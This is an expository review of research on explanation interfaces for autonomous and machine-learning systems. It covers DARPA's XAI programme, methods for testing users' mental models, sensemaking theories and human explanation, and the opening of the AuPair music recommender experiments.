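# How people come to understand autonomous systems: explanation interfaces and users' mental models

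## What users need to know about an autonomous system, and how their understanding is tested

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without step-by-step human instruction. For example, an operator might watch a small uncrewed aircraft of this kind fly a series of simulated missions, then view a replay in which its software explains its choices. She must then decide which of next week's missions to delegate to the aircraft and which to keep under human control. Training over many simulated flights produced the aircraft's rules for picking a route or breaking off a search. Nobody wrote these rules, so no manual lists them, and even the engineers who ran the training could not state them.

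In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) asked prospective contractors of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, to build explanation interfaces. An explanation interface is the part of a system that shows users why it acted as it did and lets them question or explore its reasons. Researchers have since built such interfaces for game-playing agents, cars, drones and software assistants, and some have also checked what users learned. Checking is harder than building the interface, because an operator who says she understands an autonomous aircraft after watching a replay of its flight may be right, or may simply have liked the presentation.

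### Mental models

Psychologists use the term mental model for a person's internal picture of a system, which she uses to explain what it does and predict what it will do next. The idea goes back to Kenneth Craik, who suggested that people carry miniature models of the world in their heads. In his 1983 book *Mental Models*, Philip Johnson-Laird developed it into a theory that people reason by building a small model of a situation and using it to work out what would follow, rather than by applying formal rules. Researchers in human-computer interaction then applied the concept to machines. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) explain in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a workshop proposal, that in this field a mental model is something a user builds by interacting with a system, and that her earlier knowledge and expectations shape it.

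The definition does not require a mental model to be accurate. *Micro-entries* (Block and Ragan, 2020) reports that Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist known for his work on design, thought mental models change over time, are coloured by emotion and superstition, and often include only a small part of what an interface communicates. It also cites William Rouse and Nancy Morris, who had a more orderly conception, in which a mental model lets a person describe, explain and predict a system's purpose, form, function and state. Norman's view poses the greater problem for test designers. If an operator's mental model changes, a questionnaire after an hour's training records it at only one moment, and the operator may be using a different model when delegating missions a month later.

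Researchers distinguish functional understanding, which means knowing how a system behaves and can be used, from structural understanding, which means knowing how it works inside. For example, a driver with a functional understanding of cruise control knows that the car will hold the speed she set until she disengages the control. A driver with structural understanding also knows that a control unit calculates the speed from a magnet on the drive shaft and works the accelerator through an electric motor. Functional understanding is enough on an ordinary motorway, but structural understanding helps on an icy one, because the driver can work out that if the wheels spin, the shaft will turn too fast for the car's actual speed and the control unit will calculate the wrong speed.

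Sanchez and colleagues cite experiments on older interactive devices showing that people who understand a system's inner mechanism can perform better, remember more and transfer their skill to new tasks. How far this applies to machines that learn is less clear. A neural network consists of a mass of numerical weights, and nobody can read from them what the aircraft will do in fog. A designer who wants to give users structural understanding therefore has to choose an intermediate level of description, such as which features of a situation the software weighs and how heavily. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tried to induce the two kinds of understanding separately. It gave 48 people different descriptions of an AI writing assistant, some about what it does and some about how it works, before they used it to write a cover letter. The outcome of interest was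 control, meaning how people requested, accepted or edited the suggestions and what the finished letters were like.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

The agent is the software that chooses an autonomous system's actions. Many of the agents in the studies below learned by reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. At each step the agent receives a description of the situation, the state *s*, and picks an action *a*. It then receives a number, the reward *r*, and a new state. The policy, π(*a* | *s*), gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts π to raise the expected total reward, E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …], where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent's behaviour results from training on a reward that engineers choose. An action that looks poor to the operator now may make sense because of what it allows ten steps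 later, so an explanation of it has to mention expected consequences. The policy may also do badly in states unlike any in its training, even if it flew well in the missions she watched.

### What DARPA asked for

DARPA formulated its Explainable AI programme in 2015 and funded the research from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website of the programme's software toolkit. According to Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, eleven teams built explainable systems, six of them wholly or partly for autonomous systems and the rest for data analysis. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, worked on the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

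The programme was designed for end users who depend on a system's decisions but did not build it. Its systems were meant to explain individual decisions, show users their overall strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they would behave in future. Gunning also listed helping users correct the system's mistakes, but marked that aim "perhaps". His slides turn the aims into six questions that a user should be able to answer: why the system did what it did, why it did not do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error.

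Why and why-not questions concern a single decision, and researchers call the answers local explanations. Questions about success, failure and trust concern the system across its whole range of use and call for a global explanation. The operator mostly needs a global explanation. She could receive a faultless account of every turn the aircraft made in the replay and still not know how it would cope with a moving target or a failing radio link. The programme's task for autonomous systems had this gap, because the software was to explain its past behaviour in an after-action review and the operator was then to decide which future tasks to delegate. Contractors could leave out low-level motor control and explain only the high-level decisions meaningful to a user.

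When a person and a machine work at the same time, the person also needs to predict the machine in order to coordinate with it. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for the programme, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) draw on earlier research about teams, in which coordination depends on members being able to predict one another. They cite ten rules for a machine team member, including that it must be predictable and must signal its status and intentions.

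Gunning proposed five measures of whether an explanation had worked.

| Measure | What the evaluator looks for |
|---|---|
| User satisfaction | Users' own ratings of how clear and how useful the explanation is |
| Mental model | A grasp of single decisions and of the whole system, of its strengths and weaknesses; correct predictions of what it will do and of how to intervene |
| Task performance | Better decisions and results with the explanation than without it, including on artificial tasks that diagnose understanding |
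| Trust | Appropriate trust and appropriate future use |
| Correctability (for extra credit) | Success in finding errors, correcting them and training the system further |

These figures cannot be computed from the model alone. Gunning and Aha concede that an automatic measure of explainability would be convenient, but an explanation works only insofar as it helps people, so evaluators have to run experiments with people. Gunning and Aha planned to have users work with four systems: an explainable system with its explanations hidden, the same system explaining every decision, a version giving only partial explanations, and a conventional state-of-the-art system that could not explain anything. Comparing the first two isolates the effect of the explanations. Including the conventional system shows whether a team gave up performance to make its model explainable. Gunning expected some trade-off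 between the two. His slides plot prediction accuracy against explainability for a range of learning techniques, with deep learning high on accuracy and low on explainability and decision trees the reverse, though he marked the explainability axis "notional".

The psychology team's *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) connects the measures in a diagram. Initial instruction gives the user a first mental model, which experience and explanations refine. The refined model should then lead to better performance and more appropriate trust. The paper presents these links as hypotheses, so a study may find that users are satisfied but understand the system no better, or that they understand it better but do not improve at the task. The paper's later version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), calls the diagram deficient as a psychological account and notes that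 people seldom make sense of a system in a single pass. The next section covers research on sensemaking, the process of fitting observations to an account and revising the account when they do not fit.

### Why satisfied users may still not understand

The easiest test is to ask users whether they understood. Hoffman and colleagues built a questionnaire to measure explanation satisfaction, which they define as the degree to which users feel that they understand. In the 2023 version, users rate their agreement with seven statements on a five-point scale. One statement is that the explanation has enough detail, and another is that it shows how accurate the tool is. Comprehension scales on which people rate their own understanding work the same way and have the same limits.

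The group tried to validate the questionnaire. Thirty-five people at a DARPA meeting judged whether each item was essential to the concept it was meant to measure, and the items were consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha was 0.86). Then eight volunteers from the group's own institute, all students or junior researchers, used the questionnaire to rate good and bad explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasting and phone navigation. Experts had written the good explanations, and the group wrote the bad ones to be sparse, partly irrelevant and in places false. Good explanations averaged 42.75 points and bad ones 30.00, and the group concluded that the questionnaire is valid.

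That is weak support, because the paper reports a p-value just under 0.08, above the conventional 0.05 threshold. The F statistic printed beside it, .455, would not give that p-value, but 4.55 would, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. Even a significant result would have shown only that people rate a decent explanation higher than a deliberately bad one. To learn whether the ratings track understanding, a researcher has to compare them with what the same people can predict or explain afterwards.

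Users' sense of how well they understand a system is likely to differ from what they know. People tend to overestimate their understanding of complex causal systems, a bias known as the illusion of explanatory depth, which the next section discusses. *Measures for explainable AI* adds that people may report satisfaction when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed. An explanation can do harm if it overwhelms them with detail or leaves no room for questions, because they then lose the curiosity that might have exposed the flaw. A high satisfaction rating therefore does not distinguish an operator who knows the aircraft's limits from one who is confidently wrong about them. A low rating is more useful, since designers can take it as a sign that users may ignore the explanation.

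Trust ratings have a related defect. The trust questionnaire in the same paper includes the statement that the user can count on the tool to be correct all the time. If the system has known failures, a user who agrees has misunderstood it, but her answer raises her trust score. DARPA wanted appropriate trust, and the corresponding behaviour is appropriate reliance, which means using a system where it performs well and not where it performs badly. To measure that, an experimenter has to know where the system fails and observe what users do both there and where it works. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux surveyed the methods of trust experiments in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making* and found that researchers commonly leave a definition of trust out of the protocol, which makes their findings easy to overstate and hard to compare with other studies.

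### Asking for predictions

In a prediction test, the user says what the system will do before she sees it act. An experimenter might show the operator a mission she hasn't seen, stop the recording where the aircraft has to choose, ask which way it will turn, and compare her answer with what it did. Block and Ragan consider this a concrete and meaningful measure, and it is the laboratory test closest to the problem the operator faces.

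The score can still overstate a user's understanding. If the aircraft turns back in 80 of 100 test missions, a user who has learned only that it usually turns back can score 80 per cent. What the test measures depends on which cases are chosen, and Hoffman and colleagues ask researchers to clearly justify their choice. Cases near the limits of the system's competence are more informative about a user's understanding than routine ones. Wrong answers also differ in seriousness, since expecting a blunder is a bigger misunderstanding than mistaking one good route for another almost as good. Loss in Value, a score described below with the strategy-game agent, takes account of this difference.

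A user can also predict a system's behavior correctly for the wrong reason. Suppose an operator expects an aircraft to turn back because its battery is low, while the policy responds to headwind. Headwind drains the battery, so on most missions the two occur together and her predictions are usually right. She will be wrong on the first windy day with a full charge. Hoffman and colleagues therefore want each prediction to come with a confidence rating and a free-text justification, or with a question about what the system would have done in other circumstances. Mueller and colleagues recommend interviews after the prediction task. Both additions take time because somebody has to read and code the answers.

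A matching test is quicker. The user picks, from several descriptions or diagrams, the one closest to what she believes. Block and Ragan give an example from physics teaching, in which students were shown a problem and chose which of several others they would solve most similarly. When the alternatives were well chosen, the experimenters could distinguish students who relied on surface features from those who saw the shared physical principle. However, a user can recognise a good description that she could not have produced, and the test cannot detect a belief that is missing from the list.

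### Asking for an account

Other tests ask users to describe the system in their own words. They may write a rulebook, a list of the rules they think the system follows, or teach what they have learned to an imaginary newcomer. Unlike prediction tests, these descriptions can reveal false beliefs that the experimenter didn't think to test for. Researchers usually score a description by breaking it into propositions and comparing them with an expert's. In Hoffman and colleagues' cruise control example, the expert's three-sentence explanation contains ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions, and the scorer calculates what share of them the user also mentions.

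That share suggests how complete the user's mental model is. It doesn't reflect her false statements unless the scorer counts those too, and a fluent writer will score higher than a clumsy one with the same knowledge. Scoring by comparison also requires an expert who knows how the machine works, and for a learned policy like the one in the opening example's aircraft, there may be no such expert. The scorer can instead compare the user's rules with recorded behaviour, but that tests only her account of what the aircraft does and leaves her account of its structure unscored.

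Testing users by asking them to explain a system can also improve their understanding of it. People learn more about something when they explain it to themselves, whether unprompted or at an instructor's request. Mueller and colleagues warn that experimental procedures tacitly require participants to do this. A user who has just taught back the aircraft's rules may therefore understand the aircraft better than before, even if the explanation interface didn't help her. To separate the two effects, a study needs a comparison group that answers the same questions without the interface.

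Interviews draw out more detail than written answers because the interviewer can follow up vague replies. But the results depend heavily on how well the interviewer frames the questions, and people who look back over a whole session forget details and overgeneralise. In the think-aloud method, users voice their thoughts while they work, so they don't have to rely on memory. However, they tend to fall silent when the mental load is high, which is often when researchers most want to hear from them, and reminding them to keep talking can interrupt their thinking. Replaying the session helps people recall what they were thinking, though they still invent details to fill gaps.

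Block and Ragan propose a compromise called micro-entries. Many times in a session, users write down a pattern they have noticed in the system and their explanation for it, and they go back to revise earlier entries. The dated entries let researchers see which event changed a user's mind. This method suits the drifting mental models Norman describes better than a single test at the end does. But it also makes users reflect far more than they would at work, so the entries probably overstate how well they would understand the system there.

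Drawings show how a user thinks the parts of a system are related. In a concept map, the user puts concepts in boxes and draws lines to show the relations between them. A scorer can then turn the map into propositions, as with a written account. Maps take time to make, and some techniques need practice. Card sorting is a simpler task in which users group concepts by similarity. It would show that an operator groups wind with battery, but not how she thinks either affects the route.

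One test of users' understanding does not reliably stand in for another. Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one method in every study, citing in part a study by St-Cyr and Burns in which users who drew more adequate diagrams did not make better predictions.

### Watching what users do

Task performance is the measure that the operator's employer will care about, and it avoids the weaknesses of self-report, but it is only indirect evidence of understanding. In experiments by Berry and Broadbent, which Hoffman and colleagues also cite, people could run a simulated industrial process well while their understanding of it was limited and even incorrect. The machine's own skill also affects the result. If the aircraft succeeds on nine missions out of ten, an operator who delegates everything will reach 90 per cent without knowing anything about the aircraft. Performance reveals understanding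 only if the tasks include failures that an informed user could have predicted, and the artificial diagnostic tasks in DARPA's framework allowed for such cases.

Behaviour can also show beliefs that people never put into words. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) argues this for games, where earlier researchers had relied on think-aloud sessions and surveys. In one such study, of a cooperative word-guessing game, Gero and colleagues found that players revised their mental models when the AI did something anomalous. A log of moves could record such a revision as it happened, but the moves can be ambiguous. A player who stops giving the AI a certain kind of clue may have decided that the AI cannot use such clues, or may have run out of them.

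Hoffman and colleagues suggest saving labour by testing the mental models of 10 to 12 participants in detail. If participants with better models also perform better, later studies can measure performance instead. However, such a small sample gives an imprecise estimate of this relationship. With twelve participants, an observed correlation of 0.5 between model quality and performance is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.8, so the two may be unrelated.

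### Eighty-eight studies compared

Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 empirical studies that elicited people's mental models of AI systems, and found that the studies had two different goals. Some researchers evaluate how users understand a specific system. Others probe what people believe about a whole class of systems, in order to bring out lay theories. Researchers with the first goal can score users' answers by checking them against the system. They can't score a lay theory about AI in general this way, because it doesn't describe any single system. Studying lay theories shows what beliefs people bring to their first encounter with a system, which is useful to know but provides little evidence about whether an explanation interface worked.

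The reviewers also found that researchers look for kinds of understanding other than functional and structural. Some studies assume that people understand AI by analogy, or by attributing human qualities to it. For example, the operator might think of her aircraft as a cautious junior pilot. This analogy does not explain how the aircraft works or list what it does, but she can use it to predict the aircraft's behaviour, and her predictions may be right until the aircraft does something no cautious pilot would do. She would still score close to zero on a test that counts correct statements about the software.

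Their third finding is that the type of system and the habits of the research community shape the choice of method more than theoretical commitments do, particularly in work on predictive and explainable AI and on autonomous or driver-assist vehicles. Comparing a result about cars with one about recommenders therefore also means comparing different traditions of measurement. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy derive nine practical guidelines from the review, which are meant to make researchers choose their methods deliberately and to make studies more transparent and easier to compare.

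Sanchez and colleagues sort the methods for studying mental models into four families: verbal accounts led by the researcher, such as interviews; verbal accounts led by the participant, such as think-aloud and teach-back; structured judgements, including comprehension scales and prediction tests; and artefacts, such as drawings and card sorts. Each family rests on a different assumption about what a mental model is. For example, a prediction test treats it as a source of expectations, while a drawing treats it as an arrangement of parts. They also complain that researchers use "mental model" interchangeably with related terms such as "folk theories" and "sensemaking", so it is not always clear what a study has examined.

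They expect the newest systems to make all of this harder. An AI agent that works across a person's files, applications and the web is opaque and adaptive, and a false belief about it can do serious harm. Their example is a coding agent and a .gitignore file, which lists the files that version-control software should ignore. A user who wrongly believes that the agent cannot read those files either may send passwords or other sensitive data to the company that runs the model. She could rate every explanation the agent gave her as clear and complete and still hold that belief, but asking her to predict whether the agent will open a listed file would reveal it.

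## How people make sense of behaviour and explain it to one another

A false belief about a machine can persist through many hours of use, because people interpret what the machine does using what they already believe about it. Research on sensemaking describes how this happens and what leads people to change their minds. Other research examines the explanations people give each other. Designers of explanation interfaces have borrowed from both, although the second describes conversations between people rather than with machines.

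### Fitting data to a frame

The psychologist Gary Klein developed the data/frame model of sensemaking with several colleagues. In *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2*, Klein, Moon and Hoffman (2006) observe that people trying to understand events always begin with some perspective, however minimal. They call this perspective a frame, and it may be a story, a map or a rule of thumb. In a companion paper, quoted in Andy Matuschak's reading notes, they define sensemaking as a continuous effort to understand connections in order to anticipate what will happen and act effectively. By that definition, an operator who can plausibly explain her aircraft's behaviour but cannot anticipate its next move has not finished making sense of it.

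Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007), in *FOCUS*, a report to the US Army, divide the process into six activities. Suppose the operator has watched the aircraft abandon several searches and fly home. She noticed two things, the turn for home and a low battery gauge. Sieck and colleagues call such observations anchors, and they found that people choose a first frame based on one or two of them. Her frame is that the aircraft goes home when its battery runs low. From then on, the frame affects which data she looks at, so she checks the gauge in every replay and stops looking at the wind arrow next to it. On later missions she elaborates the frame, noticing that the aircraft leaves earlier when it is far from base.

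Then it abandons a search with the battery almost full. She expected it to continue, so she questions the frame. She may still preserve it by explaining the observation away, for instance by deciding that the gauge is faulty, which is the kind of argument Sieck and colleagues call a knowledge shield. Or she may compare frames. A strong headwind or a lost radio link could explain the turn, so she looks for evidence to distinguish them and finds that the link was working. She now re-frames, with the wind as her new anchor, and returns to the earlier replays to recover the data she had ignored. If no frame she knew had fitted, she would have had to seek one, building it from causes and effects she already understood. These activities have no fixed order, and she could alternate between doubting and defending the battery frame for weeks.

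If the interface shows only the battery level when the aircraft surprises an operator, she can blame the gauge. She needs to see the readings she learned to ignore because of her earlier understanding of the aircraft, along with a past mission in which the battery was full, the air was still and the aircraft carried on.

Sieck and colleagues based the model on interviews, on old case material from firefighters, nurses and naval crews, and on experiments with army officers who specialised in information operations. In one experiment they gave participants a real case from Kosovo. US forces had withdrawn the armoured escort from a bus that carried Serb students to college, and the number of riders fell from at least 60 a day to 10. Most participants (73 per cent) identified the drop as the main problem, but few asked why the students had stopped riding: 10 per cent of laypeople, 4 per cent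 of trained novices, 23 per cent of officers with field experience and 50 per cent of the experts. The students' mothers had forbidden them to ride. Only three participants thought of the family, and experience did not make people more likely to do so. Experience therefore improved the questions people asked about an anomaly, but they still needed somebody to answer them. An explanation interface can supply the answers if the user thinks to ask.

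The studies also led Sieck and colleagues to doubt that anyone holds a complete mental model of a complex, open system. Even experts mostly had fragments, such as local causal links and familiar patterns of cues, which they assembled when a situation required it. If that is right, experts would also fail a test that scores users' accounts by completeness. A fairer test would check whether users can assemble the right fragments for a given case.

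### Searching through many episodes

The operator above had to make sense of one event, but when the evidence is spread over hundreds of recorded missions, finding it becomes a large part of the work. Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card described this kind of sensemaking in 2005, after studying how intelligence analysts work. Their account, as summarised in lecture slides from Stony Brook University, has two loops. In the foraging loop, the analyst looks for information, filters it, and extracts what seems relevant into an organised form, or schema. In the sensemaking loop, she uses the schema to develop a mental model that fits the evidence, and returns to foraging when she finds a gap.

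The slides also describe an earlier account by Russell and colleagues (1993), which gives a larger role to data that do not fit. A person chooses a representation, encodes the data in it, picks out the items that do not fit (the "residue"), and uses them to find a better representation. The operator might sort forty aborted missions into a table by battery level and distance from base. If six of them do not fit the pattern, those six are the ones to replay, and they might lead her to add a column for wind.

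This account requires a different tool from the one that helps with a single surprise. The operator needs a record of past decisions that she can search by condition, a way to collect and annotate examples, and a way to list the cases that contradict her current rule. Without these, she will probably rely on the missions she remembers, and people tend to remember the dramatic ones.

### Sensemaking among other people

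The organisational psychologist Karl Weick studied how people make sense of events in organisations, where colleagues, careers and interruptions affect what they conclude. *Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) uses each of his seven properties of sensemaking to derive a claim about how people will respond to explanations from AI.

One property is that sensemaking protects a person's identity, so Kaur and colleagues expect users to accept whichever explanation flatters them. In their example, a social media user learns that a model removed her post because of its content, her earlier violations and her predicted politics, and she focuses on the politics. Sensemaking is also social. People form conclusions with an audience in mind, so the same explanation may work in one hospital and fail in another. Three more properties are that people understand events by looking back on them,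 that their own actions change the situation they are trying to understand, and that interruptions affect what they recall. The last two are that people build on a few cues from a mass of detail, and that they stop looking once they have a plausible account.

Kaur and colleagues illustrate plausibility with a radiologist who uses a model to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. She also receives a saliency map, which highlights the areas that most influenced the prediction. Researchers had found that a model of this type relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the body, and the map highlights these along with parts of the lungs. She finds the lung highlights reasonable and may attribute those at the edge to the patient coughing and moving. In Klein's terms, explaining them away like this is a knowledge shield. The radiologist takes the map as confirmation of the prediction,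 although the highlighted markers should have made her doubt it.

As a remedy, Kaur and colleagues propose that users form their own view before they see the explanation. They take other ideas from organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as air traffic control. Software could show a doctor cases with similar inputs and different diagnoses, list the features that mattered least, or have several members of staff judge the same output separately. All of this takes user time that a busy clinic may not have. The seven claims are also hypotheses, and Kaur and colleagues illustrate each with an invented user but ran no experiment to test them.

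### Explanations between people

In a 2019 review of more than 250 publications, the computer scientist Tim Miller argued that people who build explainable AI had relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, although philosophers and psychologists had studied the subject for decades. His best-known conclusion is that explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why an event happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of some alternative, which philosophers call the foil. For example, "Why did the aircraft turn back instead of finishing the search?" and "Why did it turn back instead of landing on the ridge?" are about the same turn, but the answer to the first may be the headwind and the answer to the second the lack of flat ground.

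An interface should therefore let the user name the alternative she had in mind, because the software cannot reliably infer it. Part of the answer is then easy to compute for many agents trained by reinforcement learning, because they include an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total reward that will follow action *a* in state *s*. The difference *Q*(*s*, turn back) − *Q*(*s*, carry on) is the extra reward the agent estimates it will get by turning back. A difference of nine points means little to the operator until the designers break it down into things she recognises, such as battery saved and ground left unsearched.

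Miller also found that explanations are selective. Any event has many causes, but people mention only one or two. They favour unusual causes, and they tend to find a cause more satisfying than a statistic. The camera's weight contributed to the aircraft's early return, but that weight is the same on every mission, so the operator wants to hear about the wind. A good first answer is therefore short and identifies what was different this time. But whoever selects the cause can also mislead users by choosing the one they will find most natural over the one that had the most influence, so the full list of causes should be one click away.

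Explanation is also a form of conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that cooperative speakers follow four maxims: they say as much as the listener needs and no more, say what they believe to be true, stay relevant, and speak clearly. Listeners expect this. Mueller and colleagues point out that a listener who hears an explanation of something she already understands may conclude that she hadn't understood it after all. Software that repeated its full explanation after every turn of the aircraft would have this effect and would also be tedious. An explanation interface should keep track of what it has already shown the user and allow follow-up questions.

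Speakers can follow Grice's maxims only if they know what their listeners know. The psychologist Herbert Clark used the term common ground for the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people in a conversation share and know that they share. To maintain it, a speaker looks for a sign that the other person has understood, such as a nod or a sensible next question, before moving on. Mueller and colleagues describe how researchers extended the idea to teams, whose members agree on routines beforehand, tell each other about changes that some may have missed, watch for signs of misunderstanding, and repair it. An autonomous system can easily break common ground without anyone noticing. If engineers retrain the aircraft's policy overnight, the operator's mental model is out of date the next morning, and she won't know unless the interface reports the change. It should do so, and show examples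 of decisions the aircraft would now make differently. One of the drone systems described later was designed around common ground.

### Feeling that one understands

Users may not ask for an explanation if they think they already understand. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this illusion of explanatory depth in twelve studies published in 2002. In the first, 16 graduate students at Yale rated how well they understood 48 things, most of them devices, on a scale from 1 to 7. They then wrote detailed, step-by-step accounts of how some of these worked, including a zip, a flush toilet and a cylinder lock, and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, and fell further after a question that required real knowledge of the mechanism, such as how to pick the lock. Later studies found the same with undergraduates and with people who knew a test was coming.

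The effect was much weaker when people rated their knowledge of facts, and it nearly disappeared for procedures and the plots of films. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people confuse what they can see in front of them with what they could explain in its absence, and they found more overconfidence about devices with many visible parts. An explanation interface gives a machine more visible parts, so it might strengthen the illusion, but nobody in these studies used one. The studies suggest an easy safeguard, in which the software asks the operator, before she delegates missions, to write down how the aircraft decides when to turn back. Trying to do this would probably lower her confidence and show her what she couldn't explain.

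Explaining something might also teach the person who explains it. Michelene Chi and colleagues (1994) asked 14 eighth-grade pupils to explain each sentence of a text on blood circulation to themselves as they read it, while 10 others read the text twice. The pupils who explained improved more from a test before reading to a test afterwards. Those who produced the most explanations all arrived at the correct model of the circulation, and many of the others did not. Both groups were small. The comparison between pupils who explained more and those who explained less is weaker evidence than the comparison between the two groups, because an able pupil may both explain more and learn more.

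An interface can use this effect by asking the user why she thinks the aircraft turned, and showing its own explanation only afterwards. This is also Kaur and colleagues' remedy for the hasty radiologist, and a method of step-by-step review described below relies on it. The pupils in the classroom, however, had a correct text to check their explanations against. A user who explains a machine's behaviour to herself without such a check can become more convinced of a mistake, so the interface has to follow her account with evidence that could contradict it.

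### The questions users ask

Brian Lim and Anind Dey classified the questions users ask about context-aware applications, which sense their surroundings and act on them. Their categories also fit autonomous systems well.

| Type | The operator's question | What the software has to do |
|---|---|---|
| What | What is the aircraft doing now? | Report the current action and the readings it depends on |
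| Why | Why did it turn back? | Give the conditions that led to the turn |
| Why not | Why didn't it finish the search? | Give the conditions that ruled the alternative out |
| What if | What would it do if the wind dropped? | Run the policy on an altered situation |
| How to | What would have to change for it to finish? | Search for situations in which the policy chooses that action |

What-if and how-to questions call for counterfactual explanations, which state what the system would have done had some condition been different. A what-if question is simple to answer with a trained policy. The software changes the wind speed in the state *s* to get a new state *s*′ and computes π(*a* | *s*′). A how-to question is harder, because many different states may lead the aircraft to finish the search, and the operator wants one that she can bring about, such as a later take-off. For either question,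 the software may construct a state that could never occur, or one far from anything in training, and the policy will still produce an action for it.

What-if questions can also help people move from local to global understanding. An operator who tries ten wind speeds and sees where the aircraft's choice changes learns something about how it will behave on missions she hasn't watched yet.

*Why and why not explanations improve the intelligibility of context-aware intelligent systems* (Lim, Dey and Avrahami, 2009) compared types of explanation in a controlled study with over 200 participants. Participants saw examples of a system at work with automatically generated explanations, then took a test of how well they understood the system. Lim and colleagues reported that "why" explanations led to better understanding and stronger feelings of trust, while "why not" explanations led to lower understanding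 but adequate performance.

This result can be reconciled with Miller, even though why-not explanations are the contrastive ones. People ask "why not" when they expected something else, but these participants received the explanations along with the examples, whether or not they had expected anything. A contrast with an outcome they did not have in mind may well be harder to learn from than a plain statement of the cause. The experiment therefore supports offering why explanations by default and giving why-not explanations when users ask for them. It does not show whether the greater trust was deserved.

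### Whether machines should explain as people do

The findings about Grice, Clark and contrast come from studies of human speakers, who can explain their own behaviour by citing beliefs and desires that a learned policy may not have. The psychologist Bertram Malle found that people explain events such as a sneeze or a fall by giving causes, but usually explain intentional actions by giving reasons, the beliefs and desires on which the person based the decision to act. An example is "she took an umbrella because she thought it would rain and wanted to stay dry".

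Users will readily understand explanations that an interface gives in this form. If the aircraft has planning software with an explicit goal and a stored estimate of the wind, "it turned back to save battery because it expected a headwind" is a fair summary of data in the program. A policy network may have no stored goal and no component that corresponds to an expectation of headwind. The sentence then describes the behaviour as if somebody had reasoned it out.

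In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper with about fifty signatories, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) consider this a basic fault of the field. They object to post-hoc explanations, which designers produce for a finished model that nobody can read, often by building a second, simpler model that imitates it. One of the five false assumptions they list is that AI reasoning resembles human reasoning. They argue that explanations phrased in terms of beliefs and reasoning encourage users to attribute human rationality to statistical operations. People also give false reasons for what they do, but other people can correct them, which usually doesn't happen with a model. They cite a study of news verification in which 25 per cent of GPT-4's explanations gave incorrect reasons for a correct verdict.

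They also present the designer with a dilemma, because a faithful explanation of a large network is too complicated for a user to follow, and a simpler one leaves out or falsifies what the network does. They restate this as a logical paradox, treating the explanation as a second model of the network. If the second model matches the network completely, it is superfluous, because the network was understandable all along. If it does not, a third model has to explain how the two are related, and so on without end.

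The paradox depends on requiring an explanation to reproduce the model's computations, but an explanation can instead be judged by what it lets the user do. Suppose the operator learns the rule that the aircraft turns back whenever the headwind would leave it with less than a fifth of its charge on arrival. The network may contain nothing that corresponds to "a fifth of its charge". But if the rule correctly predicts 95 of 100 missions that were not used to derive it, she can plan with it, and nobody needs a third model to justify it. Gunning and Aha took much the same position when they chose to evaluate explanations by their effect on people. Afroogh and colleagues themselves approvingly quote other researchers who wrote that users want "an actionable understanding" sufficient for their purpose.

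However, a rule that agrees with the system on past missions may not do so in unfamiliar conditions. Afroogh and colleagues note that simplified models tend to be least accurate near the original model's decision boundaries, where a small change changes the choice and a user most needs help. The 95 per cent may consist of easy cases, so the rule needs testing on hard ones. Users' trust cannot replace that test, because in one study cited by Afroogh and colleagues, people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as real ones.

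They propose that qualified experts verify a system's outputs and certify its performance, so that users need not understand it. They compare this to acetaminophen, which people take safely although its mechanism is still partly unknown. But to take it safely, patients also need to know the dose and who should avoid the drug, which the packet states. A certificate for the aircraft would likewise have to specify which missions it covers, and the operator would still have to recognise whether a given mission is among them. Some of the evidence in the paper also favours improving explanations over abandoning them. It cites Hoffman's review of 34 explainable systems from 2019 to 2021, which found that the systems that adapted in interaction with the user helped sensemaking most, but that designers seldom built them.

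The critique is most convincing when applied to systems that explain themselves as a human speaker would. First-person reports of wishes and beliefs imply a kind of access to one's own workings that a policy network has not been shown to have. The research on listeners transfers better, because the listener is still human. She will have a foil in mind, stop at the first plausible story and overrate her own understanding, whether the explanation comes from a colleague or a program.

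## A music recommender that explained its reasoning to listeners

Between 2012 and 2015, Todd Kulesza and Margaret Burnett of Oregon State University, Simone Stumpf of City University London and several colleagues ran three experiments on whether ordinary people benefit from learning how a machine-learning system works. Two used music recommenders, and the third used a program that sorts mail. These systems keep learning from their users. When one misjudges a user's taste, only that user can correct it, and the researchers wanted to know how much the user has to understand to do so.

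### Fifteen extra minutes of instruction

For *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues built AuPair, an internet radio service with about 36,000 songs. Listeners started a station by naming an artist and could then steer it by rating songs, marking a song as too mellow, or adding guidelines such as a strong preference for garage rock. The software treated two artists as similar if people described them in similar words.

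Sixty-two people completed the study, only one of whom had any background in computer science. Everyone received a 15-minute tutorial on the controls. A randomly chosen group of 30 received another 15 minutes on how the software worked, to give them structural as well as functional understanding. They learned which acoustic features the software extracts from a recording, where it finds its descriptive words (music charts and Facebook pages, among other places), and how it weights them. A word counts for more if it applies to few artists, so "Merseybeat" steers a station better than "oldies".

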